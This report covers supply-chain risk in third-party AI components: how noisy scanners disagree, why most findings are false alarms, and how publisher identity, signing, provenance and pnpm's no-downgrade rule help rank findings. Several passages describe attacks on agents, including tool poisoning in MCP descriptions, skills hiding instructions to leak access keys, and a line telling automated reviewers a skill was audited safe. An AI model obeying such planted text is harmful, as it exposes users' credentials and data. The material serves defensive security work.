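# Lineage, publisher trust and provenance in ranking the risk of third-party AI components

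## Third-party AI components and noisy security findings

Third-party AI components are models, datasets, agent skills, tool servers and software packages that outsiders publish and that an AI system loads, runs or reads. Developers download them from registries, which are public services that list or host components. Most registries let almost anyone publish, and some publishers spread malware. Registries and security companies therefore scan components, but their scanners raise far more alarms than anyone has time to check. One way to sort the alarms is by the component's origin, such as the account that published it, that account's past conduct, the project that built it and the earlier work it copies. The idea comes from software security, where researchers have studied attacks through third-party code for years. Much of the evidence on agent skills dates only from 2026.

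### What people install, and what can go wrong

A model file stores the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine its outputs. The weights cannot run code by themselves, but many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, and loading a pickle file can run whatever code its maker put inside. Known cases are rare. *ShadowPickle* (2026) reports that an earlier project scanned about 760,000 models on Hugging Face, a large registry for models and datasets, and found 91 malicious ones, though that count includes only those the project's own detector could recognise. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that attackers have also disguised malware on Hugging Face as datasets and AI applications.

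An agent skill is a folder containing a file of instructions for an AI agent, named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, open files and use online services. According to *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the agent always sees the name and short description of every installed skill, but reads the full instructions only when a task seems to call for them. It then follows them with its user's permissions, so instructions written in English can have the same effects as a program.

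*From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, analyzes a malicious skill called "Yahoo Finance" on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. The skill's setup steps told Windows users to download a password-protected archive and run the program inside. They sent Mac users to a disguised script that fetched Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that the security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, and that 335 of them used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there.

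An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a database query or a calendar booking, to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an interface that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) counted 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. A server's code runs with the user's credentials, network access and files, so a hostile server can steal data directly. It can also manipulate the agent's model, which reads the server's descriptions of its tools. An attacker can hide instructions in those descriptions, such as an instruction to open a file of passwords before each tool call. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.

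Software packages are the oldest of these components. npm, the JavaScript registry, holds more than 3.57 million of them, and PyPI, the Python registry, holds nearly 640,000, by the count in *CHASE* (2026). Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* that npm automatically runs any install scripts a package declares, with the user's full privileges, before the developer has called any of the package's code. AI software depends on packages too. In March 2026 attackers put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway on PyPI, and used it to harvest credentials and cloud keys, according to TechCentral's *Hackers are hiding malware behind AI agents that antivirus cannot see*.

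Registries differ in how much they control. ClawHub hosts the skills it lists. Skills.sh, a larger marketplace, links to GitHub repositories. It has no login for publishers and indexes a skill when somebody installs it with the Skills.sh command-line tool, provided usage reporting is on. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) counted 86,800 skills on Skills.sh and 18,412 on ClawHub in March 2026. ClawHub had 65,175 by late June, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), so skills are being added faster than a human team could read them.

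### Three ways of inspecting content

Content analysis inspects a component's code, instructions or weights. Each alarm it raises is a finding, which a reviewer weighs as evidence. A finding on a harmless component is a false positive. Tools produce findings in three main ways, and the gaps in each are fairly well understood.

Rules search for patterns, such as a function call that starts a shell command or a password written into the code. They are fast and repeatable, but they can't determine what the code is meant to do. Guo and colleagues describe this as a gap between capability and intent, because the same call can launch a build script or give an attacker remote control. They ran 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. One of them, Packj's static mode, flags any package that uses one of 56 sensitive functions. It caught 98.7% of the malicious packages but also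 flagged 6,234 of the harmless ones.

A rule's accuracy depends on what it looks for. Kraishan checked 294 findings on MCP servers by hand and judged 56% of them real. The figure was 93% for dependencies not pinned to a specific version, which a rule can detect from the text alone. It was 17% for command injection, because whether those findings are real depends on whether outside text ever reaches a shell.

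Kassis and colleagues, who maintain a library of 163 scientific skills, report that a scan of the library in August 2026 produced 988 findings, 34 of them critical. Three rules accounted for 28 of the critical findings. Those rules fire when a skill both reads an environment variable and contacts the network, as a skill does when it reads its own access key and calls the service the key belongs to. The maintainers had reviewed all 33 critical findings from the previous month's scan and concluded that none were valid. They were judging their own work, but the pattern is easy to check.

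Malware engines check files for exact fingerprints of known malware, characteristic stretches of its code, or web addresses with a bad reputation. VirusTotal pools the verdicts of about 70 such engines. They are good at detecting known malware but handle prose badly. No engine flagged the "Yahoo Finance" skill, since its archive held almost no code and the malware was hosted elsewhere. Google Cloud describes a similar case, in which a malicious settings file in a coding challenge went undetected for several days.

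In language-model review, a model reads a skill's instructions and scripts and describes what they would do. VirusTotal's version, Code Insight, did catch the "Yahoo Finance" skill. ClawHub adopted it in February 2026. *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the registry looks up each skill's fingerprint and sends unknown skills to Code Insight. It then approves skills judged benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. OpenClaw's maintainers warned that a well-hidden instruction could still evade detection.

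Detection also depends heavily on what the reviewing model is given to read. In the npm comparison, SocketAI skipped everything past 20 files in a package and was instructed to challenge its own earlier findings. It caught 44% of the malicious packages. IntelGuard used the same underlying model but gave it reports of known malware for comparison, and caught 94%. Even a model that reads code well may still report what the code can do when the reviewer needs to know whether it was written to do harm. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) mentions a skill that openly copies a user's meeting notes to local files. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a scanner that combines rules with a language model, gave the skill a risk score of 100, while the registry itself reasonably rated it clean.

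All three methods miss what happens after the scan. A skill can fetch its real instructions from a server each time it runs, and the server's owner can change them later. Running a component in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, gives a more accurate picture of its behavior, but Koc and colleagues consider this hard to do for a whole registry.

### Scanners rarely agree

The amount of disagreement is surprising, even for such different methods. Holzbauer and colleagues collected the scan results that two marketplaces publish and also ran two tools, the Cisco Skill Scanner and a classifier based on GPT-5.3.

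| Marketplace | Scanner | Run by | Skills that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | OpenClaw Scanner | marketplace | 41.9% |
| ClawHub | GPT-5.3 classifier | researchers | 38.8% |
| ClawHub | VirusTotal | marketplace | 36.2% |
| ClawHub | Cisco Skill Scanner | researchers | 16.7% |
| Skills.sh | GPT-5.3 classifier | researchers | 27.3% |
| Skills.sh | Cisco Skill Scanner | researchers | 14.0% |
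| Skills.sh | Agent Trust Hub | marketplace | 13.8% |
| Skills.sh | Snyk | marketplace | 7.7% |
| Skills.sh | Socket | marketplace | 3.8% |

The marketplaces' own scanners thus fail between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. Part of that spread reflects differences in the skills, because both of the researchers' tools also failed more skills on ClawHub, where 44% of skills contain a script, compared with 12–16% in the other collections. But the choice of scanner matters more, since switching scanners on ClawHub alone raises the fail rate from 17% to 42%.

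Overlap is a better test than totals of whether the tools agree on which skills are bad. The five tools used on Skills.sh all scanned the same 27,111 skills. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one tool, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five. The researchers also found that the flagged share is higher when counted by repository. At least one marketplace scanner flagged 19% of the skills on Skills.sh, but 46% of the repositories contained at least one flagged skill.

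Koc and colleagues ran the comparison on a larger set, 67,453 ClawHub skills as of 31 May 2026. Their three scanners, static rules, VirusTotal and SkillSpector, correspond roughly to the three methods. Several of the researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the registry, and others for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 skills were flagged by all three.

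They measured agreement between pairs of scanners with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If *p* is the share of skills on which two scanners give the same answer and *e* is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each one flags skills, then kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three pairs scored between 0.045 and 0.082. For example, VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills and SkillSpector flagged 32,856. If each had flagged that many at random, they would have had about 2,545 in common, and the actual overlap was 3,286.

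The scanners look for different things, so low agreement between them does not by itself mean that they are wrong. SkillSpector mostly reports skills with too much authority or too little disclosure, while VirusTotal mostly reports malware. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills that the registry finally classified as suspicious and 7% of those it classified as malicious. VirusTotal flagged 13% of the suspicious skills and 73% of the malicious ones.

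Both studies measure disagreement rather than accuracy, because neither has human-checked labels at scale. Holzbauer and colleagues had two people look at 18 repositories. Koc and colleagues took their labels from the registry's automated review, which is itself a language model.

Xiong and Zhang have since measured scanner accuracy on a small scale. Two annotators with security experience labelled 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanner results. The sample represented a pool of 276 skills whose files could be matched exactly. The language-model scanner found 61% of the skills the annotators flagged, VirusTotal 25% and static rules 22%. Precision, the share of flagged components that deserved the flag, ranged from 51% for VirusTotal to 75% for static rules, with wide margins of error. The annotators flagged anything that warranted human review, a much looser standard than malice, and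 69 of the 180 skills met it. Precision would probably be lower for malware, because malware is rare and precision falls steeply when the target is rare.

### Why most findings are false alarms

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Take 10,000 components, of which 30 are harmful. A scanner catches 27 of the 30, which is good, and also flags 10% of the 9,970 harmless ones, or 997. A reviewer now has 1,024 findings, and 27 of them are real. Precision is 27 / 1,024, or 2.6%. The general formula is

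precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the base rate (the share of components that are harmful), *s* is the share of harmful components that the scanner catches, and *f* is the share of harmless ones that it flags. When *b* is tiny, *f* decides nearly everything. Catching all 30 harmful components would lift precision only to 2.9%. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 0.1% would lift it to about 73%.

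The invented base rate of 0.3% is close to recent counts. ClawHub's automated review flagged 206 of the 67,453 skills as malicious, which is 0.3%. The security company ESET (2026) analysed 900,000 skills from several repositories between March and May 2026 and counted just over 3,000 malicious ones, also 0.3%. Both counts come from detectors, so they include the detectors' errors. Rates also vary widely. Koi counted 341 malicious skills out of 2,857, or 12%, and at that rate about 55% of the same scanner's alerts would be correct.

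Benchmarks tend to hide the problem because they contain so much malware. GuardDog, a rule-based tool, reached 97% precision in the comparison by Guo and colleagues, where nearly half of the packages were malicious. It wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 10% if only 0.3% of packages were malicious. That estimate is probably somewhat low, since the harmless packages in the benchmark were popular ones, which set off more false alarms than ordinary packages do.

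*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites false-positive rates of 15–30% for PyPI detectors and more than 4,000 false alerts a week for analysts to inspect. It describes organisations that respond by loosening their tools or switching them off. In an earlier survey that *CHASE* cites, people who run package registries named false positives as a major barrier to automatic scanning.

One way to reduce false alarms is to build stricter detectors, which has worked fairly well for packages. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial on 91,949 PyPI packages with a detector tuned to flag 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms. In a separate test, *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 newly uploaded packages, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. However, strict settings usually miss more malware, and the evidence for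 skills is much less encouraging so far. A skill's danger often lies in ordinary sentences about ordinary capabilities, which are hard to distinguish from harmless instructions.

### Sorting findings by origin

The other answer is to leave the scanner unchanged and use facts about each component's origin to decide which of its findings a reviewer reads first. To continue the invented example, suppose the reviewer has time for 120 of the 1,024 findings. If the reviewer picks them at random, about three will be real. Suppose also that accounts less than a month old published 20 of the 27 harmful components and 100 of the 997 harmless ones that the scanner flagged. A reviewer who starts with new accounts still reads 120 findings but catches 20 harmful components. The other seven, from older accounts, remain unread, perhaps permanently.

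The gain from using facts about origin to rank components depends on whether those facts are more common among harmful components than among harmless ones that trigger the same scanner. Attackers may also learn which facts lower their components' risk ranking. Registries already rely on such facts to some degree. About a quarter of ClawHub's malicious verdicts had no positive scanner result and were based on provenance (evidence of where a release came from), metadata and moderation history.

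People often call all of this "trust", which blurs four separate questions:

- Who published the component? The answer is an account, which need not belong to the author.
- What does it descend from? It may be a new version of something, a copy of another person's skill or a model that someone trained further.
- How did its publisher behave before? This covers earlier releases, their quality and any malware among them.
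- What does it do? Only its content and its behaviour when it runs bear on this directly.

A component can look safe by one criterion and risky by another. A known OpenClaw maintainer published a skill on ClawHub for controlling Roku television devices. It works as described, and Koc and colleagues describe its author as genuine, but it also contains poorly disclosed channels that can receive commands without clear access control. The registry marked it suspicious. Attackers have also copied existing skills and added code that steals credentials later on, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. In those cases the original skill was respectable but the copy's publisher was hostile. Xiong and Zhang argue against a single trust score because it would average such good and bad results together.

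## Who published it: accounts, names and signatures

A component's publisher is only an account, so reviewers who want to know who is behind it also look at names, badges, keys and signed records. These prove different things, and most prove less than they seem to, although people often treat them all as proof of identity.

### Accounts, namespaces and badges

An account is a login at a registry or at a code host such as GitHub. A release under an account proves that somebody who could log in to it, or who held one of its access tokens (long passwords that programs use to publish), uploaded the release, but not who that person was. In March 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, and published two malicious versions from it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed this attack and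 11 others that used stolen credentials, with 41 malicious releases in all. For 21 of the npm releases, the publishing account could be identified or inferred, and in every case it had published the same package before.

Accounts still help link components to each other. VirusTotal traced 314 malicious ClawHub skills, including one called "Yahoo Finance", to a single account. But the link is easy to break. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the security company Snyk, notes that the same malicious skill reappears under new IDs or new authors.

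A namespace is the part of a component's name that belongs to an account or organization. On Hugging Face, a model called AIOrg/Translator_v1 is in the namespace AIOrg. Whoever holds AIOrg today controls what people download under it, but you can't tell from the name whether the same party held it last year or whether the holder has any connection to a company with a similar name.

A platform displays a verified badge after some check of its own, so the badge's meaning depends on that check. On GitHub, a badge on an organization's page means the organization has shown that it controls a web domain. On Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models, a green check mark beside a Hugging Face model meant that Google had confirmed the model could run there. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found models on Vertex AI that Google still listed as verified although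 their publishers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. Both work at Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

### Signing keys

A signing key is a secret number that its holder uses to compute a signature for a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since someone with the secret key signed it. It doesn't identify the signer, so the user has to learn from another source whose key it is. A thief who copies the secret key can produce equally valid signatures.

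The value of a signature also depends on whose key made it. npm signs every release with the registry's own key, which proves that the file passed through npm but nothing about who published it. Maven Central, the main Java registry, requires publishers to sign every file with their own PGP key. Apache Software Foundation projects list their keys in public files, which can be used to check a new key. Santos-Grueiro found 30 key changes in Apache packages, and the projects' lists contained the new key in 29 of them. Another 27 key changes were in packages outside Apache, and the signatures alone could not show whether those changes were legitimate.

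### How keyless signing works

Long-lived keys are a burden, since maintainers must store them safely for years. Keyless signing replaces them with a key that exists for a few minutes, so the name is a little misleading. It relies on a workflow, which is a script that a service such as GitHub Actions runs to build and publish a project. The signing goes as follows:

1. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token, a short signed statement of which repository, workflow file and branch or tag the run belongs to. (A branch is a line of development, and a tag is a label on one exact state of the code, usually a version number.)
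2. The signing tool creates a new pair of keys. It sends the public key and the token to Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a free certificate authority.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity in the token. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the release and throws the secret key away. A public log records the signature and the time.
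5. The user's tool later checks that Sigstore issued the certificate, that the signing happened before it expired, and that the signature matches the downloaded file. It then compares the identity in the certificate with the one the user expects.

The identity is stored in a certificate field called the Subject Alternative Name. For undici, a web client from the Node.js project, the field contains the repository nodejs/undici, the workflow file release.yml and the branch main. When a project calls a shared workflow from somebody else's repository, the field contains that other repository, and a separate field records where the source code came from. Santos-Grueiro found that the two repositories differed for only one package in the first sample, but a tool that reads the wrong field would misjudge all of that package's releases.

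Most of the protection comes from the final comparison, because anyone can open a GitHub repository and get a valid certificate for it. A keyless signature proves that a particular workflow signed a particular file. The user must already know whether that workflow belongs to the project they have in mind, and the signature doesn't show whether the code is harmless.

### Attestations and trusted publishers

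An attestation is a signed record of the workflow that built or published a release. npm calls its version provenance, and PyPI calls its a publish attestation. Both use keyless signatures. A reviewer can use an attestation to trace a package file to the repository and workflow it came from, which is very useful for checking findings, but the attestation doesn't prove that the repository is the right one. An attacker with a stolen npm token could build a malicious release in their own repository and attach genuine provenance from there.

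A trusted publisher is a workflow that a maintainer has authorized in the registry to upload releases. The registry verifies each upload using the workflow's identity token, so there is no password or long-lived token to steal. A release from a trusted publisher is proof that the registered workflow uploaded it, but not that a maintainer read or approved the code. Attackers who gained control of such workflows have published malware through them.

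Registering a trusted publisher also leaves the older ways of publishing open unless the maintainer closes them. npm and crates.io, the Rust registry, let maintainers block uploads made with tokens. This setting would have stopped 20 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, which attackers published with a stolen token alone, but not the other 21, which they published from a stolen account. The setting was on for 18 of the 26 sampled Rust packages that had a trusted publisher.

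Attestations and trusted publishing often appear together, but either can exist alone. crates.io supports trusted publishing and records the repository, run and commit, but issues no attestation. On npm, a workflow can log in with an ordinary token and still attach provenance.

### What five registries make public

Much of this evidence exists only on some registries. Santos-Grueiro collected the public records of 815 packages from five registries. Each package had at least four releases since April 2024. The table gives the percentage of packages that had each kind of evidence for at least one release.

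| Registry | Publisher | Source repository | Build workflow | Provenance | Signing key | Keyless signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 100 | 86 | 42 | 43 | 100 | 43 |
| PyPI | 40 | 87 | 37 | 40 | – | 40 |
| Maven Central | 100 | 91 | – | – | 99 | – |
| crates.io | 100 | 94 | – | 13 | – | – |
| RubyGems | – | 63 | – | – | – | – |

A column can mean different things for different registries. The publisher is an account on npm and crates.io, but only the project's registered namespace on Maven Central. PyPI names a publisher only for uploads with an attestation, so for 60% of its packages the records do not identify the uploader of any release. The 13% for crates.io refers to its unsigned record of trusted publishing. RubyGems and Maven Central also serve keyless signatures through separate channels, for 5.9% and 0.1% of the sampled releases.

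A scoring system that gives points for provenance will therefore score a Ruby package lower than a JavaScript one for reasons unrelated to either publisher. Comparisons within a registry are safer, but they have a similar problem because it is normal for packages to lack provenance, even those from well-known projects. In three later samples, 51.4% of popular npm packages had provenance, against 25.9% of packages from the rest of the registry. These samples overrepresent packages that release regularly, so the share across all of npm is probably lower.

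Registry operators know whether each upload came from a token, a browser login or a trusted publisher, but the public records don't distinguish the first two. Santos-Grueiro recommends that registries publish this detail, because it would separate a maintainer's manual release from an upload with a stolen token.

### Pinning the signer

Few users know in advance which workflow should sign a package. An identity pin avoids this problem by recording who signed or published earlier releases and raising an alert when that changes. Security engineers call this trust on first use, because the user accepts whatever identity appears first.

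Santos-Grueiro replayed several pins on real release histories. A pin needs one signed release to set it and another to compare against it, and 165 npm and PyPI packages had at least two keyless-signed releases. The table shows how many of these packages would have set off at least one alert.

| What the pin compares | All (165) | npm (79) | PyPI (86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository, workflow file, and branch or tag | 75.8% | 67.1% | 83.7% |
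| The same, but accepting any tag | 30.3% | 48.1% | 14.0% |
| Repository and workflow file | 13.9% | 20.3% | 8.1% |
| Repository only | 7.9% | 10.1% | 5.8% |

The strictest pin performs badly because many projects build each release from a new tag, such as v2.1 and then v2.2. The tag is part of the identity in the certificate, so the signer appears to change with every version. On PyPI, 74.4% of these packages sign only from tags, compared with 17.7% on npm, which is why accepting any tag helps PyPI so much more. GitHub's verification tool ignores the branch and tag by default, so 75.8% is an upper bound on what users of existing tools would see.

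But ignoring them completely can discard useful information. Of 23 packages signed from several branches, 15 used separate branches to maintain older versions, and for those 15 the branch reflects a real difference in how a release was made. Santos-Grueiro suggests pinning the repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and still checking the branch for projects that sign from maintenance branches.

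Even a well-tuned pin gives weak evidence of an attack. The signer pin raised no alerts on the 41 reconstructed malicious releases because none carried a keyless signature to compare. A pin that accepts any account that has published the package before missed all 21 npm releases with a known publisher. Also comparing the account's e-mail address would have caught both malicious axios versions, because the attacker had changed the address. But it would have raised 17 more alerts in 12 packages across the samples, and a future attacker could avoid detection by leaving the address unchanged. A rule that blocks releases with weaker provenance evidence than earlier ones catches some attacks that these pins miss.

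Most alerts that remain after filtering out routine changes reflect real changes of publisher or key. Many of these changes have innocent causes, so an alert is a good reason to review a release but weak evidence that it is malicious. Santos-Grueiro found 81 alerts where a package had switched to or from a trusted publisher. In 68 of them, an npm package had moved from an account to a trusted publisher, which usually makes it safer. The owner in a repository's name can also change because a project has moved, as it did when the Rust project wasm-bindgen moved to its own GitHub organization.

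### When a name changes hands

Pins on names have a deeper weakness: they rely on a name always belonging to the same party. This fails whenever a platform lets a stranger register a name that its previous owner has given up.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested the assumption on agent skills. The command-line tools of two marketplaces, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, download skills directly from GitHub. When a developer changes their GitHub username, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, but anyone can register the old username. If an attacker registers it and creates a repository with the old name, the old link leads to the attacker's repository. GitHub permanently retires the names of repositories that have passed a download threshold, but less popular ones remain exposed.

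The researchers registered the abandoned usernames and typed the old repository names into GitHub's form without creating the repositories. This showed whether GitHub would allow the takeover and left the redirects working. They found 121 skills that pointed to seven vulnerable repositories. Skills.sh listed 77 of them and SkillsDirectory the other 44. The most popular repository had 159 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). On Skills.sh, which publishes download counts, the median vulnerable skill had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032.

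That is a tiny fraction of the skills on the two marketplaces, but it is a minimum, because the researchers had to register each account by hand and only tested repositories with at least five stars. They have kept the usernames so nobody else can use them. ClawHub is less exposed because it hosts its own skills.

Hugging Face has the same problem with models, and the consequences can be worse there because loading a model may run code. Saraf and Balassiano describe two ways it can happen. In the simpler one, an organization deletes its account and its models disappear. Programs that load those models fail until a stranger registers the organization's old name and uploads a model with the same name as the deleted one. The programs then load the stranger's model.

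The other way is harder to notice. An organization transfers its models to a new owner, perhaps after an acquisition, and Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name. If the organization then deletes its old account, an attacker can register the name and upload a model there. The redirect stops, and requests go to the attacker's model. Nothing breaks, so the model's users have no reason to check.

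The Unit 42 researchers demonstrated this on Vertex AI and on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent. Both platforms offered Hugging Face models whose publishers no longer existed. On each platform, the researchers took over one such publisher's name, uploaded a model that opened a remote connection back to them, and deployed it. This gave them access to the machines running the models. On Vertex AI they reached an isolated container with limited reach, while on Azure they gained the permissions of the model's endpoint. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to model names anybody could register.

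After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began to scan daily for models without a publisher and block their deployment. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but described no fix by either in its article and warned that the risk still existed in September 2025. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Claiming inactive username*, someone replied that the platform doesn't remove inactive accounts or give their names away. That protects publishers who stop logging in, but not the users of models whose publisher has deleted the account.

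The best defense is to request a model by its commit as well as its name. A commit is a saved state of a repository, and its identifier is computed from the contents, so a new owner can't put a different model behind the old identifier. The download fails instead. The drawback is that fixes don't arrive until somebody updates the identifier. For components requested by name alone, dates offer a partial check. If the account was created after the first known release under its name, the name has probably changed hands.

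### Lookalike and borrowed names

An attacker can also register a name that resembles an existing one, which is easier than taking over the original. The copied skills that TechRadar reported on had slightly misspelled names, and the attackers waited for a good number of downloads before adding the harmful code. One family of skills reached more than 1.7 million installs, counting repeat installs by the same user. The security company Zenity, which uncovered the campaign on Skills.sh, also found hundreds of empty names that the attackers seemed to be holding for later. Vercel, the company behind Skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but anyone who had installed one still had to delete it themselves.

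Scanners usually look for such names by counting the single-letter changes that turn one name into another. "Axos" is one change away from "axios", for example. This takes little compute, but short names often resemble each other by accident, so the method works better when the component with the similar name is also new and copies the contents of the popular one.

The author's name inside a component is even weaker evidence, because it is just text. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills, 6,637 of which it classified as malicious. One of these was a set of software-testing guidelines with "snyk-labs" in the author field. It contained an invisible instruction to open the Calculator program, a customary way for security researchers to demonstrate an attack harmlessly. Snyk's researchers may have written it as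 a demonstration, or someone else may have used their name. The author field doesn't show which, and a site called TomeVault had redistributed the skill in any case.

Other malicious skills in the collection used reassuring names. A skill called "agent-hardening" claimed to check an agent's memory for hidden text but contained hidden text itself. Its last line told automated reviewers that a firm called ZeroLeaks had audited the skill and found it safe. Four skills named "api-helper" instructed agents to send access keys to an outside server. VirusTotal found that 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code and worked entirely through written instructions. In such components, a respectable name or a claimed audit can be part of the attack.

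### Signing for models, skills and MCP servers

Signing is less developed for AI components than for ordinary packages. For models, the main effort is a signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, which released version 1.0 in April 2025. A large model can consist of dozens of files, so the tool computes a fingerprint of each file and signs the list of fingerprints. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore's keyless method. Users can then detect whether anyone has changed, added or removed a file.

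NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalog this way. Hugging Face doesn't require signatures, and most models there have none. A signature would stop the attack that Unit 42 demonstrated only if users checked who had signed, because the new owner of an old name can also sign a malicious model. A signature also doesn't show how the publisher trained the model.

Skill marketplaces require at most a login from publishers. SkillsDirectory and ClawHub both require a GitHub account. A login ties a skill to an account on that marketplace, but a skill folder normally carries no signature, so this link is lost when somebody copies the folder elsewhere. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that marketplaces keep unchangeable copies of skills, authenticate publishers more strongly, retire abandoned names and publish clearer provenance.

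The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, controls names more strictly. Each server's name begins with a GitHub username or a web domain, and the publisher has to log in to that GitHub account or prove control of the domain. The registry stores only descriptions of servers, and the code is hosted on npm, PyPI or a similar service. To stop people from listing packages that aren't theirs, the registry requires each package to contain the matching server name.

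This proves that the same party controls the listing and the package. Evidence of how the code was built has to come from the package registry, so an MCP server on npm may have provenance while a similar one elsewhere has none. Many MCP servers run on their operator's machines and offer nothing to download. Their users can confirm which domain answers a request, but the operator can replace the software behind it at any time.

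## How a new release compares with earlier ones

Reviewers can compare a new release of an established package with the record of how its earlier releases reached the registry. Missing provenance means little by itself, but it is worth investigating when the same package had provenance last month.

The comparison mainly helps against stolen tokens and accounts. An attacker with a maintainer's npm token usually uploads a malicious version directly, without going through the workflow that normally builds the package, so the release lacks the evidence the workflow would have added. But honest maintainers sometimes upload releases directly too.

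### The no-downgrade rule

pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has offered a rule of this kind since November 2025. It is off by default, and Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that turn it on. According to pnpm's release notes, the check reads three facts about each version: when it came out, whether a trusted publisher uploaded it, and whether it has provenance. In pnpm 10 it works as follows:

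1. Give every version of the package a rank: 2 if a trusted publisher uploaded it, 1 if it only has provenance, and 0 if it has neither.
2. Take all versions that came out before the one the user wants, whatever their version numbers. If the user wants a stable version, leave out test versions such as betas.
3. Find the highest rank among them.
4. If the wanted version ranks lower, stop the whole install with an error.

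In symbols, if *r*(*v*) is the rank of version *v* and *t*(*v*) is its publication time, pnpm refuses *v* when

*r*(*v*) < max { *r*(*u*) : *t*(*u*) < *t*(*v*) }

*pnpm 10.21*, an announcement by pnpm's lead maintainer, Kochan, gives the example of a package that a trusted publisher used to release and that now has only provenance, or no evidence of trust at all. The ranks don't depend on which repository the provenance names.

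A lapse in provenance can affect later releases and other packages. In July 2024, version 6.19.3 of undici-types, a package of type definitions, was published without provenance, although it came from the same account as before. pnpm blocks that version and the seven after it, until 7.1.0, which had provenance again. Some versions of @types/node, a very common package for TypeScript projects, depend on one of the blocked versions, so they fail to install too.

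Comparing each version only with the one just before it would avoid most of this, but it would miss most malicious versions, because attackers often publish several in a row. In 2025, an attacker published eight malicious versions of nx, a build tool. Only the first directly followed a version with provenance, so this comparison flags only that one, while pnpm's rule flags all eight.

### What the rule costs

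In September 2026 Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of 1,997 npm packages using pnpm 10.29.3 with the rule turned on. The rule blocked 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages (1.6%) and 76 of 997 randomly chosen packages with very recent updates (7.6%). It blocked 9.2% of a second random sample drawn a week later.

The blocked release was usually a dependency, meaning a package that the requested one needs. A single release can therefore stop many installs, and 34 releases caused all 92 failures. Ten of the 34 were backports, which are releases for an older version line, meant for users who haven't moved to the newest one. These ten caused 53 of the failures.

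One backport, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. semver is a small library that compares version numbers, with about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023 its maintainers fixed a flaw that let attackers make programs hang, and published the fix with provenance as version 7.5.2. In July a maintainer copied the fix to the 6.x line and published it by hand, without provenance, as 6.3.1. Since 7.5.2 came first and has provenance, pnpm refuses 6.3.1 as a "possible package takeover". The project has published no 6.x version since, so packages that need 6.3.1 can't be installed without an exemption.

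However, the rule blocks only 83 of the 18,225 stable npm releases in the study's four samples, or less than 0.5%, and 66 of the 83 belong to one package. That is a good rate for someone sorting scanner findings. Reviewing an extra release is much less trouble than dealing with a failed install, so the rule probably works better as a reason to review a package than as a reason to refuse it. Santos-Grueiro also recommends that tools present these alerts as prompts for review.

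### Which attacks it catches

To measure the benefit, Santos-Grueiro inserted the 41 reconstructed malicious releases into the histories of their packages. The rule flags 17 of them, in 5 of the 12 incidents. Those five are the only incidents in which the package already had provenance, an attestation or a trusted publisher before the attack. The registries have deleted the malicious releases, and in two of the five incidents their lack of provenance is inferred from other facts.

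The rule can miss malicious releases and flag harmless ones, and it does both with LiteLLM, the AI gateway. pnpm doesn't install Python packages, but the same ranking works on PyPI attestations. LiteLLM had no attestations before the attack of March 2026, so its malicious versions didn't rank below earlier ones. The project adopted attestations afterwards but didn't use them for every release, and the rule flags 56 of its harmless versions.

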